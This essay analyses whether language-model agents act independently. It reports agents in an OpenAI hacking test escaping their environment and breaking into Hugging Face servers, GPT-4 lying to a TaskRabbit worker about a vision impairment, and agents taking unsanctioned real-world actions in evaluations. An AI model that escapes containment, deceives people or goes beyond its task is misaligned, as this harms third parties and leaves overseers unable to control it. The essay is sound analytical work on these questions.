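# What counts as nontrivial independent action by a language model, and how to test for it

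## What is the dispute about, and what do its words mean?

A large language model is a trained network that takes in text (and often images) and produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Most people first used them as chatbots, which replied to a message and then did nothing until the person typed again. Companies now also connect the models to software that can browse the web, run programs and send messages, for hours if needed. Informed people flatly disagree about whether such a system has ever done anything of consequence on its own. The dispute is over "nontrivial independent action", and people use each of those three words in more than one sense.

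### Two claims about the same systems

Some writers argue that a language model only answers prompts and has therefore never done anything on its own. Others argue that systems built on these models already act without people choosing their steps. Much of the recent argument is about one event in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking puzzles got out of a closed test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

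The computer scientist Cal Newport takes the sceptical view in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* He writes that a language model cannot break into anything by itself, because all it does is "generate reasonable next tokens in response to input prompts", and that a separate control program prompted the model and carried out the plan. Relying on Newport's account, the writer Cory Doctorow says more bluntly in *LLMs are real, AI is fake* (2026) that the chatbot "isn't really directing the operation", since a simple Python program keeps prompting it for the next step. The research paper *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) makes a more careful version of the argument, saying that current agents "remain mostly reactive" because the usual designs and benchmarks all assume that a developer formulates the task.

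The plainest statement of the opposite claim is a headline, *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*. The article, by Loreben Tuquero (2026) for the fact-checking outlet PolitiFact, covers the Hugging Face break-in and is milder than its title. It defines agents as systems that "work on their own to complete tasks directed by humans", which means humans still assign the tasks. A smaller case had started the same dispute in February. In *Malicious AI*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) relayed a programmer's complaint that an agent "autonomously wrote and published a personalized hit piece" after the programmer rejected its code. A reader, Daniel Feenberg, commented that nobody can call this autonomous without seeing the prompt.

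The dispute is more about words than facts. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, denies that the agent went rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks "rogue" fits if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, rather than malicious goals of the model's own. Both men accept that OpenAI set a task and that the agent found a way of doing it that OpenAI had not wanted.

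The sceptics also concede more than their titles suggest. Newport writes that the model came up with a "quirky (but rational) plan", and that a test of this sort means letting the software and the model "act entirely on their own". Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, an essay by Eryk Salvaggio, grants that nobody sat at a computer and told the agents to hack Hugging Face. But Salvaggio argues that this excuses no one, because OpenAI switched off the safeguards, set puzzles that no model had ever solved and failed to monitor the run. Rod Trent's *Don't Blame the Bot* (2026) makes the same complaint about companies in general. Trent says that people still give an agent its goal, though they often leave out the method, and that they remain responsible for the result. This claim about responsibility can be right even where no person chose the step, much as a dog's owner is responsible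 when the dog bites someone.

### Model, scaffold, tool call, agent

A model's output is text, so ordinary software around the model has to read it and carry out any actions. This software is the scaffold, which many writers call a harness. A tool call is structured text that the scaffold picks out and executes, such as a web request, a shell command (an instruction to a computer's operating system) or an email.

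Doctorow describes how the parts work together on a hacking puzzle. The program sends the model a description of the challenge and asks how to start. The model returns some commands. The program runs them, adds whatever came back to the original description and sends the whole lot to the model again, because the model does not follow events between one request and the next. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, reduce the cycle to planning, acting and observing, and they do not count a system as an agent unless it has such a loop. An agent in this sense is a model together with a scaffold and tools, able to take several steps toward a goal. (Reid and colleagues keep "harness" for the looping program and "scaffold" for the software that adds tools and memory. Newport's "harness" covers both, and nothing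 in the dispute hangs on the difference.)

Dan Davies (2026), in *a bad tool always blames the workman*, asks the reader to imagine a macro, a small recorded program of the kind people write in Excel, that emails a friend to ask for help with some code. It runs whatever code the friend sends back, and if the code fails, it emails the friend the error message and waits for another try. Replace the friend with a chatbot, he argues, and you have an AI agent. Davies says he adapted the idea from Doctorow, who credits Newport, so these three accounts are one account. It is still sound, and Reid and colleagues describe much the same machinery without sharing the scepticism. In the analogy, the macro ensures that there will be a next step, while the friend, or the model, determines what that step is.

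Davies objects to the word "agent" because its connotations of agency distract people from the macro. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) find no widely accepted definition and compare the wording of two leading companies. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes systems in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". If the definition includes independence, anyone who agrees that a product is an agent has already conceded that it acts independently. A useful definition has to assume less and imply nothing about intentions or consciousness.

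The verbs also need careful definition. When Reid and colleagues write that an agent "plans", they mean that it produces outputs which people would associate with planning if a human had produced them. "Choose" and "decide" can be used in the same way, although some philosophical accounts of agency require more, such as goals that belong to the system itself. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, show that one can take what AI agents do seriously without settling what they are. They describe modern AI as a vast store of written culture that can narrate itself and act out the narrative on the world, and they reject both the enthusiasts' view of it as a machine god and the critics' view of it as a parrot.

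Most agents start when somebody types an instruction, but some start on a schedule. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy on "Claws", programs such as OpenClaw that add scheduling and a kind of persistence to an ordinary agent. A timer that starts an agent at set intervals is called a heartbeat, and it lets the agent act without a new human message.

### The three conditions

Take the phrase apart and it contains three conditions, which a system can meet separately.

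The system must have acted, meaning that its output changed something outside the conversation without a person carrying out the change. A chatbot that recommends a recipe doesn't meet this condition, because a person still has to cook the food. The action must also be nontrivial. This excludes actions that nobody worries about, such as a thermostat turning on a boiler without anyone choosing when.

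Independence causes most of the trouble, because people use the word for at least three different things:

- Independence of initiation: no person triggered this particular piece of activity.
- Independence of direction: the agent, not a person, chose the subgoal or the means in question.
- Independence of supervision: no person reviewed or approved the step before it took effect.

In Newport's account of the Hugging Face break-in, someone at OpenAI started the test, so the model did not have independence of initiation. It had independence of direction, at least over the means, because it came up with the plan, and independence of supervision, because no human was in the loop. Hobbhahn says nothing that contradicts this. In Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'*, Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, describes the same mixture, in which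 people set the goals but "agents ultimately decide how they'll get there".

An invented case shows that some of the conditions can be met without the others. Lina runs a bakery, and her flour supplier has just sent a letter announcing a price rise. In the first version, she writes a complaint, asks a model to improve the wording and sends the email herself. In the second, she tells the model to deal with the letter. It drafts a reply offering to sign a longer contract at the old price, and she reads the draft and sends it. In the third, Lina has given an agent access to her mailbox, a heartbeat that starts it at six every morning, and a standing instruction to keep costs down. One morning it reads the supplier's letter and sends an email cancelling the contract while Lina is asleep.

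| Version | Who started it? | Who chose what to write? | Who approved it before it went out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lina writes and sends, with a model's help | Lina | Lina | Lina |
| A model drafts, Lina approves | Lina | Mostly the model | Lina |
| An agent wakes on a timer, writes and sends | Nobody, for this email | The agent | Nobody |

If installing the timer and writing the standing instruction were enough to make the cancellation Lina's, no machine that people built and switched on could ever act independently. The claim that a person is always behind a model's actions would then be true by definition, whatever language models do. It is more useful to ask about the particular email. Suppose Lina had no timer and typed "sort out my inbox" before going to bed. The model would lose independence of initiation but keep the other two kinds, and the supplier would still receive a cancellation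 that Lina neither chose nor saw. Most disputed cases resemble this second version.

In the third version, the agent acts independently whether it cancels a contract or thanks the supplier for the letter, but only the cancellation could plausibly count as nontrivial.

Permission is a separate matter from independence. An unauthorised action is one outside what the operator (the person or organisation that configures and starts the agent) or an affected third party permitted. Lina might have been happy for her agent to cancel contracts, in which case its email was both independent and authorised. An action can also be unauthorised without any independence on the part of the tool, as when a burglar uses a crowbar. The word "rogue" conflates the two ideas. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, as Tuquero reports him, applies it to agents that take actions not explicitly outlined in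 their instructions. Since people mostly leave the method out of their instructions, that would cover much of what any agent ordinarily does.

### Capability, propensity and occurrence

Capability is what a system can do, propensity is what it tends to do, and occurrence is what it has done. The Hugging Face affair, as described in *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026), involves all three. OpenAI was running a benchmark of how well AI can hack, which measures capability, and the run ended in a real intrusion, which is an occurrence. The tendency in the paper's title is a propensity, which neither a benchmark score nor a single intrusion can measure.

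Arguments go wrong when people treat evidence for one of these as evidence for another. In 2024 the historian Yuval Noah Harari told American television audiences that GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, had tricked a person into solving a captcha, the distorted-letter puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. He said the model went to TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and claimed to a worker that it had a vision impairment. Nautilus' *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* compares his story with the transcripts of the Alignment Research Center, which ran the experiment. The researchers had told the model to hire a human. They gave it a TaskRabbit account, a credit card and a false name, used the site on its behalf, and prompted it when it lost track. Harari's audience heard that the model had thought up the whole scheme, but the transcripts are evidence only of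 a capability to produce, with a lot of help, a lie that deceived a suspicious worker.

Even after this correction, the model still made up the excuse about its eyesight, so that single step had independence of direction. Nautilus replies that such an excuse is statistically likely given the training data. That may well explain how the model arrived at the excuse, but it does not mean that a researcher chose it.

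Inferring how often agents tend to do something from the fact that they have done it is just as risky. Britain's AI Security Institute found that agents took unsanctioned real-world actions in 10 of 122 evaluation runs, or about 8%, Live Science reports. This is not a reliable estimate of how often agents misbehave in general, or even on solvable tasks, because errors in the set-up had made some of the tasks difficult or impossible to complete as expected, and some agents looked for other routes when they got stuck. Hobbhahn told Scientific American, in a later article, that similar behaviour at several developers suggests a stubborn problem rather than a quirk of one company's training, but that the science is too immature to show whether it is inevitable.

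Sceptics make the same kind of mistake in the other direction. Newport argues that getting round internet restrictions and hacking into servers are exactly what the tested systems are for. That explains why the agents could break in, but not who picked Hugging Face as the target. Doctorow makes a similar argument about the agents' habit of passing notes on improvised message boards, which he calls a trick that American schoolchildren have known for two decades. The agents may still have used it without being told to.

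*Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* says that the usual benchmarks always supply the task. If so, they give an agent no opportunity to start something unasked, and the absence of initiation from their results is not evidence that agents lack the capability or the propensity for it.

### Why the answer matters for catastrophic risk

Evidence about independent action bears directly on how seriously to take loss of control, and hardly at all on misuse. A person who wants to attack a power grid or build a weapon with a model's help needs only a capable model, and is just as dangerous if the sceptics are right that models only answer prompts. In loss-of-control scenarios, AI systems follow a course that people did not choose and can no longer stop, which requires a system to take a consequential step that nobody picked or checked. According to Reid and colleagues' summary, the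 *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, treats agent failures as a distinctive risk because humans have fewer opportunities to intervene. That concern is about supervision, and initiation, on which the sceptics lay most weight, matters less to it because people can lose control of a run they started themselves.

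## Does acting through tool calls and APIs count?

When Lina's agent cancelled her flour contract, the model produced a few dozen tokens and other programs did the rest. Some of those programs probably received their instructions through an API (application programming interface), an agreed format for requests between programs. Sceptics conclude that the model only wrote text. Tracing the email from the model's output to the cancelled contract helps us judge whether they are right.

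### One tool call from start to finish

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document that accompanied GPT-4 in 2023, reproduces a prompt in which the machinery is easy to see. An outside tester had connected the model to six tools, including a literature search, a purchasing tool and email, and asked it to find and order a chemical relative of a leukaemia drug. The prompt describes each tool in a line or so. It tells the model to write a thought, then the name of an action, then the input for that action, after which an "observation" will follow. The email tool expects an address, a subject and a body, separated by vertical bars. With Lina's mailbox in place of the chemistry, a call in this format would go as follows:

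1. The heartbeat goes off at six. The scaffold puts together one long text containing the list of tools, the standing instruction to keep costs down and the supplier's letter.
2. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After enough rounds the text contains a thought, the word "Email", the mill's address, a subject line and a cancellation.
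3. The scaffold halts the model at the point where the observation belongs. Without this halt, the model would probably carry on and write the observation too, inventing a reply from a mail server that nobody had contacted.
4. A parser, which is a piece of code that looks for a fixed pattern in text, finds the tool's name, checks that such a tool exists and splits the input at the bars. If the model has misspelled the name, the call fails here and the scaffold returns an error message.
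5. The scaffold passes the address, subject and body to a mail program, which logs in with Lina's password and sends the message. The mill now has a cancellation.
6. The mail program reports success. The scaffold adds the report to the text as the observation and sends everything back to the model, which produces either another action or a final answer that ends the run.

Newer systems mostly use labelled fields instead of vertical bars, but the order of events is the same.

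The scaffold controlled which tools were available, whose password they used, how much of the history the model received, and whether a call needed approval. Its code didn't mention flour. The model's output determined that there would be an email, who would get it, what it would say, and whether anything would happen next.

### The text-only objection

The objection starts from an undisputed description. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a producer of text that learned in its initial training to predict the next token in a document. Text by itself changes nothing. If Lina had printed the cancellation and left it in a drawer, she would still have a flour contract. The parser, the mail program and the password made the difference, and people built or supplied all of them. So, according to the objection, the model emitted text and other software acted.

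The philosopher John Holbo (2023) argues in *Half-Baked Thoughts On Whether We Should Fear AI* that GPT-4's words mean nothing to GPT-4, and that it will therefore "never do anything besides emit strings of meaningless text". On this view, a model that appears to be trying to escape has only produced text that looks to us like an escape attempt.

The causal argument is independent of the argument about meaning, and it proves too much, because it would also imply that Jean-Dominique Bauby didn't write his own book. After a stroke in 1995, Bauby, a French editor, could move little except his left eyelid. He composed *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly* by having an assistant recite the alphabet and blinking when she reached the letter he wanted. Other people did all the physical work of writing, and Bauby only selected one letter after another, but nobody thinks the assistant was the author.

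Donald Davidson's essay "Agency" (1971) gives the general reason. "We never do more than move our bodies," he writes; "the rest is up to nature." One of his examples is a queen who kills a king by pouring poison into his ear. She only moves her hand, but she has killed him, and she didn't have to do anything further to kill him. Davidson holds that this is a single action with several true descriptions, some of which include more of its consequences than others. People can also act through machinery, as when someone turns on a light by flipping a switch.

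J. L. Austin pointed out in his lectures *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) that uttering certain sentences performs an action instead of describing one. Someone who says "I resign" to the right person in the right circumstances has resigned. Cancelling a contract likewise consists of sending certain words to the other party, so a model that does this by email has no further physical act to perform.

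Both comparisons have limits, though. Davidson lets us describe an action in terms of its effects, but only if it is already an action, meaning that a person did it intentionally under at least one description. A sneeze doesn't qualify, whatever it causes. His account therefore answers the claim that only the other software acts, but it leaves open whether a system without intentions can act at all. Holbo's point about meaning belongs to that question too. Austin's speech acts require a speaker with the right standing. A passer-by who shouts "I cancel the flour" outside the mill cancels nothing, and the model's words took effect only because they came from Lina's account. That makes Lina legally responsible for the cancellation, though it doesn't mean she chose the words. American commercial law has had the term "electronic agent" for programs in this position since 1999.

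The comparison with people is unfair to the model in one respect. A general who orders a bombardment depends on soldiers who could refuse. The parser in Lina's scaffold checks the spelling of the tool's name but not whether cancelling is a good idea, so the model's output is more directly connected to its effect than the general's order is.

### Is the actor the model, or the model plus the scaffold?

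A sceptic can accept all this and say that the whole assembly acted. That seems right, but people disagree about which part of it deserves the credit. A speaker at a World Science Festival discussion attributed most of the progress of the last couple of years to the harness, meaning the loops, conditionals and Python interpreters outside the language model. If that is true, perhaps the harness is what acts.

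Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, doubt that there is a stable unit to credit. They note that a model has no memory between requests, that it can answer the same question differently on two occasions, and that a small change of wording can produce a large change in the answer. In the simplest case, repeated calls to a model without memory or tools, an observer has only a query and an output, and cannot separate "the agent" from the model, the prompt or the situation that the prompt describes. Perrier and Bennett think that adding memory and tools does not fully solve this problem.

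Perrier and Bennett's argument is a serious problem for anyone who wants to say what "the same agent" tends to do from one month to the next, but it is less of a problem for a single email. They accept that corporations, which also have no bodies, get their identity from stable institutional practices such as law. A run of Lina's agent has a log, an account and a start time, which are enough for the mill to find out where its cancellation came from.

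Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, reject the question. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency is a status people ascribe to one another and to things. It can therefore vary with the observer, and they think it is a mistake to look for it inside a model. They also suspect that talk of "agentic" models helps companies shift blame onto software. They may well be right about the word and the blame, but whether the mill would have received a cancellation with a different model in the loop does not depend on the observer. They also discuss the sociologist Bruno Latour, who defines an actor as anything that makes a difference. That definition is far too broad, since it includes hammers and door closers, but it suggests a useful procedure.

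In a substitution test, the tester picks a specific effect, keeps the scaffold, and replaces the model with a weak one or a random token generator to see whether the effect still occurs. The tester then restores the original model, replaces the scaffold, and checks again. Each combination needs many runs because the outputs vary.

Suppose Lina has a fixed workflow instead of an agent. Every morning at six, a script takes the newest letter, has a model summarise it in one sentence, and emails her the result. If a random generator replaces the model, an email still arrives at six, but it is gibberish. In an open loop, the model's output determines every next step. If a random generator replaces the model there, its tokens almost never form a valid call, so the parser returns one error after another and no message reaches the mill. The results below are inferred from how the two systems work,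 not from experiments.

| Effect | Same scaffold, random model | Same model, different scaffold | What the effect depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow: Lina gets an email at six | Still happens | Stops, unless the new script also sends one | The scaffold |
| Workflow: the email correctly reports the price rise | Stops | Still happens, if the new script passes on the letter | The model |
| Open loop: the mill gets a cancellation | Stops | Probably still happens, if the new scaffold has the same tools and instruction | The model, for the choice; any suitable scaffold, for the means |

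The different scaffold has to offer the same tools and permissions. Removing access to the mailbox would prevent the cancellation whether the model or the scaffold had made the decision, so it wouldn't show which one did.

Substituting a weak model is usually more informative than substituting random tokens. Random tokens won't parse as a tool call, so they show only that the original model could format one. A weak model that can format a call but is poor at everything else tests whether the choice depended on the original model. If the weak model cancels the contract as often as the original, the letter and the instruction had made cancelling the obvious thing to do.

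A fixed workflow can also leave a consequential choice to the model. Suppose a script prompts the model for one word, "keep" or "cancel", and acts on the answer. The original model outputs "cancel" in 90 runs out of 100, while a coin toss would produce it in 50. The model accounts for the 40 extra cancellations, and the other 50 come from whoever made cancellation one of only two options. Knowing whether a system is a "workflow" or an "agent" therefore isn't enough to tell whether an effect counts as the model's independent action, because the answer can differ between two effects of the same system.

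The results are clear for the sceptics' own examples. Davies's macro would keep emailing error messages indefinitely to a friend who typed at random. The control program in Newport's account would have prompted a random text generator as regularly as it prompted OpenAI's model, but the break-in would not have happened.

We can also swap the operator's instruction. If Lina had written "cancel any contract whose price goes up", the agent's email would have carried out her choice, however capable the model was. In the best-known early case of a model using a tool, whether the model acted independently also depends on what it was instructed to do.

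### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC) early access to GPT-4 to test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. The system card describes the TaskRabbit episode, which Harari later retold, in five short points that omit most of what people did. According to these, the worker asked whether the model was a robot, and the model, prompted to reason out loud, concluded that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse. Vice's coverage quoted from the five points.

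The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives a fuller account in *The TaskRabbit example*, a six-page annotated transcript. Staff told the model to hire a human so that the person could open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee but makes new customers solve one first. ARC had not yet built a browsing tool, so a researcher stood in for one. The model wrote commands to open a page, click a button or type into a field, and the researcher carried them out and described in text what the page showed. The researcher was "fairly forgiving" when a command was ambiguous.

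The model did a good deal within those limits. It wrote the job description, offered $20, picked a worker from the list and answered the worker's questions. The worker opened the account, which completed the assigned task before anyone had mentioned robots. The model then wrote in its reasoning that it should check that the account worked. *Modern-day Ghost Stories*, an essay critical of the press coverage, claims that ARC staff directed this login, but the transcript shows it as the model's own step.

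At the login page, the model met another CAPTCHA and proposed delegating it to a second copy of itself. The researcher replaced this proposal with a sentence pointing out that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The model followed this hint, sent the worker a screenshot and got an answer, but the site presented another CAPTCHA. The worker then asked whether the model was a robot, and the model gave its false excuse. It later left a five-star review and a 10% tip. When it returned to the login page, the CAPTCHA had expired, and the researcher ended the run before the model got into the account.

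According to *Modern-day Ghost Stories*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell noted in her analysis of ARC's initial report that GPT-4 had massive human support and that its task was simply to communicate with a worker. The transcript supports her account. ARC explains that it helped the model past apparently trivial obstacles in order to explore abilities just beyond its reach, and that it dropped this kind of help in its later evaluations. OpenAI reported at the time that the versions ARC tested were ineffective at replicating autonomously.

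The substitution test distinguishes the model's steps from the staff's. If the researchers had deleted the instruction to hire someone, the model probably would not have hired anyone. Some direct evidence supports this. The one time the model had to find its own way past a CAPTCHA, with a willing worker already in the chat, it suggested asking another copy of itself. Using a human was the staff's idea both times, but the model came up with the login check and the claim of a vision impairment. A much weaker model given the same prompt, browser and hint might have told the worker the truth or replied with nonsense.

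A researcher did the clicking in the browser but, unlike a cook with a chatbot's recipe, left the choices to the model. Apart from tidying up unclear commands and replacing one line of reasoning, the researcher passed on what the model wrote. A browsing program could have done the same job, and ARC believed that one would not be hard to build. A person who relays a model's output without selecting any of it acts as a scaffold, so the choices were still the model's. But the model was not acting unsupervised, because the researcher saw the lie before the worker did and typed it in anyway.

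Holbo uses the same episode for the opposite purpose. He compares it to a play in which GPT-4 generated half of a story about an AI tricking someone, the handler acted as narrator, and the worker unknowingly spoke a few lines. It was, he says, "Just a story about actions. Not actions." The comparison has a precedent in Austin, who held that a promise made by an actor on stage does not count as a promise. But stage promises are void because the actors and the audience all treat them as void, and the worker, who took the job, solved two puzzles and got paid, did not know about the play.

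Holbo grants that what GPT-4 did was "just as consequential as if it really did it", but he still worries about prediction. A person who carries out a small plan to escape may well go on to form a larger one, whereas a successful imitation of a small plan is weaker evidence that a successful imitation of a large one will follow. In a follow-up post, *Do As Do Does, Part Deux*, Holbo (2023) accepts that extinction by "mere mindless mimicry" would be morally no better than deliberate extinction, but insists that it remains unclear which actions predict which others. This is a sensible warning against inferring a propensity from a single action, but it gives no reason to deny that the action occurred.

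### Advice that people carry out

If a person can be a mere relay, a chatbot that only gives advice may also be an agent, and some people argue that it is. A system that can't send email can still write plans, and if people carry them out, the results are the same as if the system had done so itself. On this view, a system is an agent unless people ignore everything it tells them.

The usual reply is that whether acting through tool calls and APIs counts depends on how the system's outputs are selected. A powerful agent is worrying because it produces whichever output will bring about a certain result, so its output changes if you change how you respond. An adviser in the strict sense gives the true output, whatever you intend to do about it.

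Suppose Lina asks whether the mill will lower its price if she threatens to leave, and suppose that a threat would in fact save her money. A system that selects its answers so as to cut her costs will say yes if she tends to follow advice. If she tends to do the opposite of what it recommends, it will say no, because that is the answer that gets her to make the threat. A system that selects for truth gives the same answer to both Linas. (The distinction blurs for predictions that affect what they predict. A forecast that the mill will go bankrupt could come true because all of its customers read it, and truth alone then doesn't determine which forecast to make.)

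This reply works well for questions of fact and less well for requests for plans. If Lina asks which email would get the mill to lower its price, the correct answer is, by definition, an email that would do so. Someone who asks a truthful system what code to put into a robot, and then uses it, has also introduced selection for results, although they are at least the results that the person asked for. Existing chatbots also don't select purely for truth. After GPT-4's initial training, OpenAI adjusted it through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. People often rate true answers highly, but this training still selects for an effect on the reader, namely approval.

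So an adviser does not act when a person reads its plan, understands it and decides whether to follow it, although the advice can still steer that person if something has selected it for its effects. But the person has to actually make that decision. If Lina asks for a program to manage her orders, gets two thousand lines of code and runs them without reading them, she is in much the same position as the researcher who typed in GPT-4's messages, except that the researcher had read them.

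## Must a system have goals of its own before it can act?

Because Davidson ties action to intention, his account can't classify the cancellation of Lina's contract until we know whether her agent can intend anything. Other writers define agents without relying on human intention, and their definitions vary widely in what they include. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders call anything that initiates a change in its environment an agent, and they accept that this covers earthquakes as well as people. The philosopher Maud van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, objects that "agent" then explains nothing that "cause" or "force" would not. She is right, because we learn nothing about language models by calling them agents in a sense that also covers earthquakes. The strictest definitions exclude every existing AI system.

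### Agents that maintain themselves

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde compared definitions of agency from AI, robotics and biology. They found that the definitions share a core idea of an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in some environment. They derive three conditions for agency from this idea.

- Individuality: the system itself, and not an observer, determines where it ends and its surroundings begin.
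- Interactional asymmetry: the system is a source of activity, and doesn't merely undergo what outside forces do to it.
- Normativity: the system regulates its activity by norms.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar is the standard example. Its metabolism makes the membrane that separates it from the water. It would fall apart without food, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it, regardless of what anyone thinks. It also propels itself, unlike a drifting grain of sand. Barandiaran and colleagues think some systems simpler than a cell would also qualify, and they don't restrict agency to living things.

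One argument for the individuality condition is a regress. A desk, a lamp and a pen make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If every agent got its boundaries from an observer in this way, we would have to ask where the observer's boundaries came from, and so on without end. The argument shows that some things must be individuals in their own right, but not that only those things can act, which a sceptic about language models would need to show.

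In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the three conditions to language models. They argue that a model lacks individuality because people build and maintain it. It also lacks normativity, because its training objective comes from outside and nothing bad happens to it if it gets an answer wrong. Asymmetry is less clear-cut. They compare a model answering a prompt to something rolling downhill along a fixed, though probabilistic, path. But when a scaffold feeds the model's outputs back to it, the model partly reshapes the hill as it rolls. They accept that scaffolds increase the asymmetry, but still deny that the result is a genuine agent.

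Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything* (2024), reach the same conclusion with a shorter argument. A map doesn't know the way home, they write, and language models are tools too. The models perform "our tasks", or more strictly "do not really do anything at all". Most of the argument is about knowledge. Someone who sees green, yellow and red lights appear in turn on a wall can predict the next colour without knowing there is a traffic light outside, or what would change the sequence. Goddu and colleagues think no amount of prediction produces an understanding of what it is to make something happen.

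The traffic-light argument works best against a system that only watches. An agent in a loop issues a command and gets the result back, and developers now train many models by rewarding outputs that succeed. Both go beyond watching, though they may still not amount to understanding.

The claim about "our tasks" also confuses end goals with sub-goals. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, agree that people mostly set the end goals of current AI agents, but point out that the agents form sub-goals and plans. Lina set the task of keeping costs down, but her agent added cancelling the flour contract to the plan. Many human employees also work toward goals that someone else set, and we still count what they do as action. Chai and Railton list seven capacities, including planning, learning and autonomy, that a system can have to different degrees, rather than setting a single threshold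 for agency. They credit even a robot vacuum cleaner with a little agency.

Conditions this demanding are also poorly suited to giving early warning of a loss of control. A bacterium meets them, but an agent that breaks into a company's servers does not. The software that came closest to meeting them would probably be a system that paid for its own computing and replaced its own copies when they failed. Safety researchers call this autonomous replication and adaptation, and it is one of the outcomes they most want to prevent. By the time software met the conditions, people might be unable to switch it off. This is a reason not to use Barandiaran and colleagues' definition for early warning, though it is not a criticism of the definition within cognitive science, the field they wrote it for.

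### A threshold that software could pass

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, look for a threshold for agency that includes humans and higher animals without requiring life or consciousness. They think three factors always influence what an agent does: its accessible history (what this particular individual has learned and done), its adaptive repertoire (the ways it can act, which it can extend) and its environment. In their view, an agent must also alter these factors through its behaviour and form new goals while pursuing the ones it started with. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns from other monkeys to crack food open with a stone may go on to try cracking anything it finds.

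Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil apply this to two systems from 2023. Park and colleagues built a simulated village called Smallville, where ChatGPT controlled each character. Each character started with a one-paragraph biography, recorded everything it did, and now and then summarised its recent memories to guide what it did next. The researchers prompted one character, Isabella, to organise a Valentine's party. She invited nine others, three of them invited more, and the characters who accepted changed their plans for the day. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think these characters are agents within the simulation, although Park and colleagues deny that the characters have genuine agency.

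The other system, Coscientist, uses GPT-4 to plan and run chemical reactions with real laboratory equipment after a one-line request. It fails the test because its four tools are fixed and its memory resets after every experiment. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil suggested combining the two designs, and thought that systems meeting their conditions might exist by the time their paper came out.

A system that mixes real chemicals falls below this threshold, even though characters who go to an imaginary party meet it. This makes sense if the aim is to find individuals whose behaviour develops from their own past, but it means a system can have serious effects in the world without meeting the threshold.

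An outsider can easily check some parts of the threshold, such as whether an agent keeps notes between runs, whether deleting them changes its behaviour, and whether it can write itself new tools. The requirement of new goals is harder to apply. If Lina's agent starts comparing the prices of other mills every morning, people will disagree about whether that is a new goal or a means of keeping costs down. The same difficulty arises with the monkey, which presumably cracks things open in the hope of food.

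### Agents that respond to consequences

Under Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, something is an agent if we can usefully understand its behaviour as the pursuit of an objective. For example, the easiest way to predict a chess computer is to ask which move would help it win, and this works whatever is going on inside the computer. But "usefully" is vague, since even a rock blocking a pipe behaves as if it were trying to stop the water.

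In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that a system is an agent if it would change its policy, its rule for choosing what to do, if its actions had different effects. The rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. A mouse that chooses right can get the cheese in two ways, by going right when the cheese is there or by slipping left when the cheese is there instead:

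0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Choosing left gives it only a 0.30 chance. Now suppose an experimenter changes q to 0.1 and lets the mouse learn this over many trials. The chances for left and right swap, and a mouse after the cheese will start choosing left. It will also switch if the experimenter keeps q at its original value and changes p to 0.25, so that the mouse usually slips. If both change at once, right is the better choice again. A clockwork mouse that always turns right does as well as the real one at the original settings, so we can tell them apart only by changing the settings.

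A thermostat fails this test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn the heater on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it together as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because the policy doesn't change after training ends.

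A language model's parameters are usually frozen too, but the system it runs in may still adapt. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because humans usually adapt when they learn that the consequences of their actions have changed, and they note that ordinary language is an easy way to tell humans about such a change. We can tell Lina's agent in the same way. Whether this changes its policy or only gives a fixed policy a different input depends on where we draw the agent's boundary. If the agent includes the scaffold and the text it accumulates, its policy changes when that text does.

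The definition suggests an experiment. Suppose leaving the mill would save Lina $2,000 a year. In half the runs, the supplier's letter mentions a cancellation fee of $100, and in the other half the fee is $10,000. If the agent usually cancels when the fee is low and rarely when it is high, its choice depends on what the choice would bring about. Further runs should change something conspicuous but irrelevant, such as the mill's name, to check whether the agent reacts to any change at all. Unlike the substitution test, which identifies the component an effect depended on, this experiment tests whether the choice was sensitive to its consequences.

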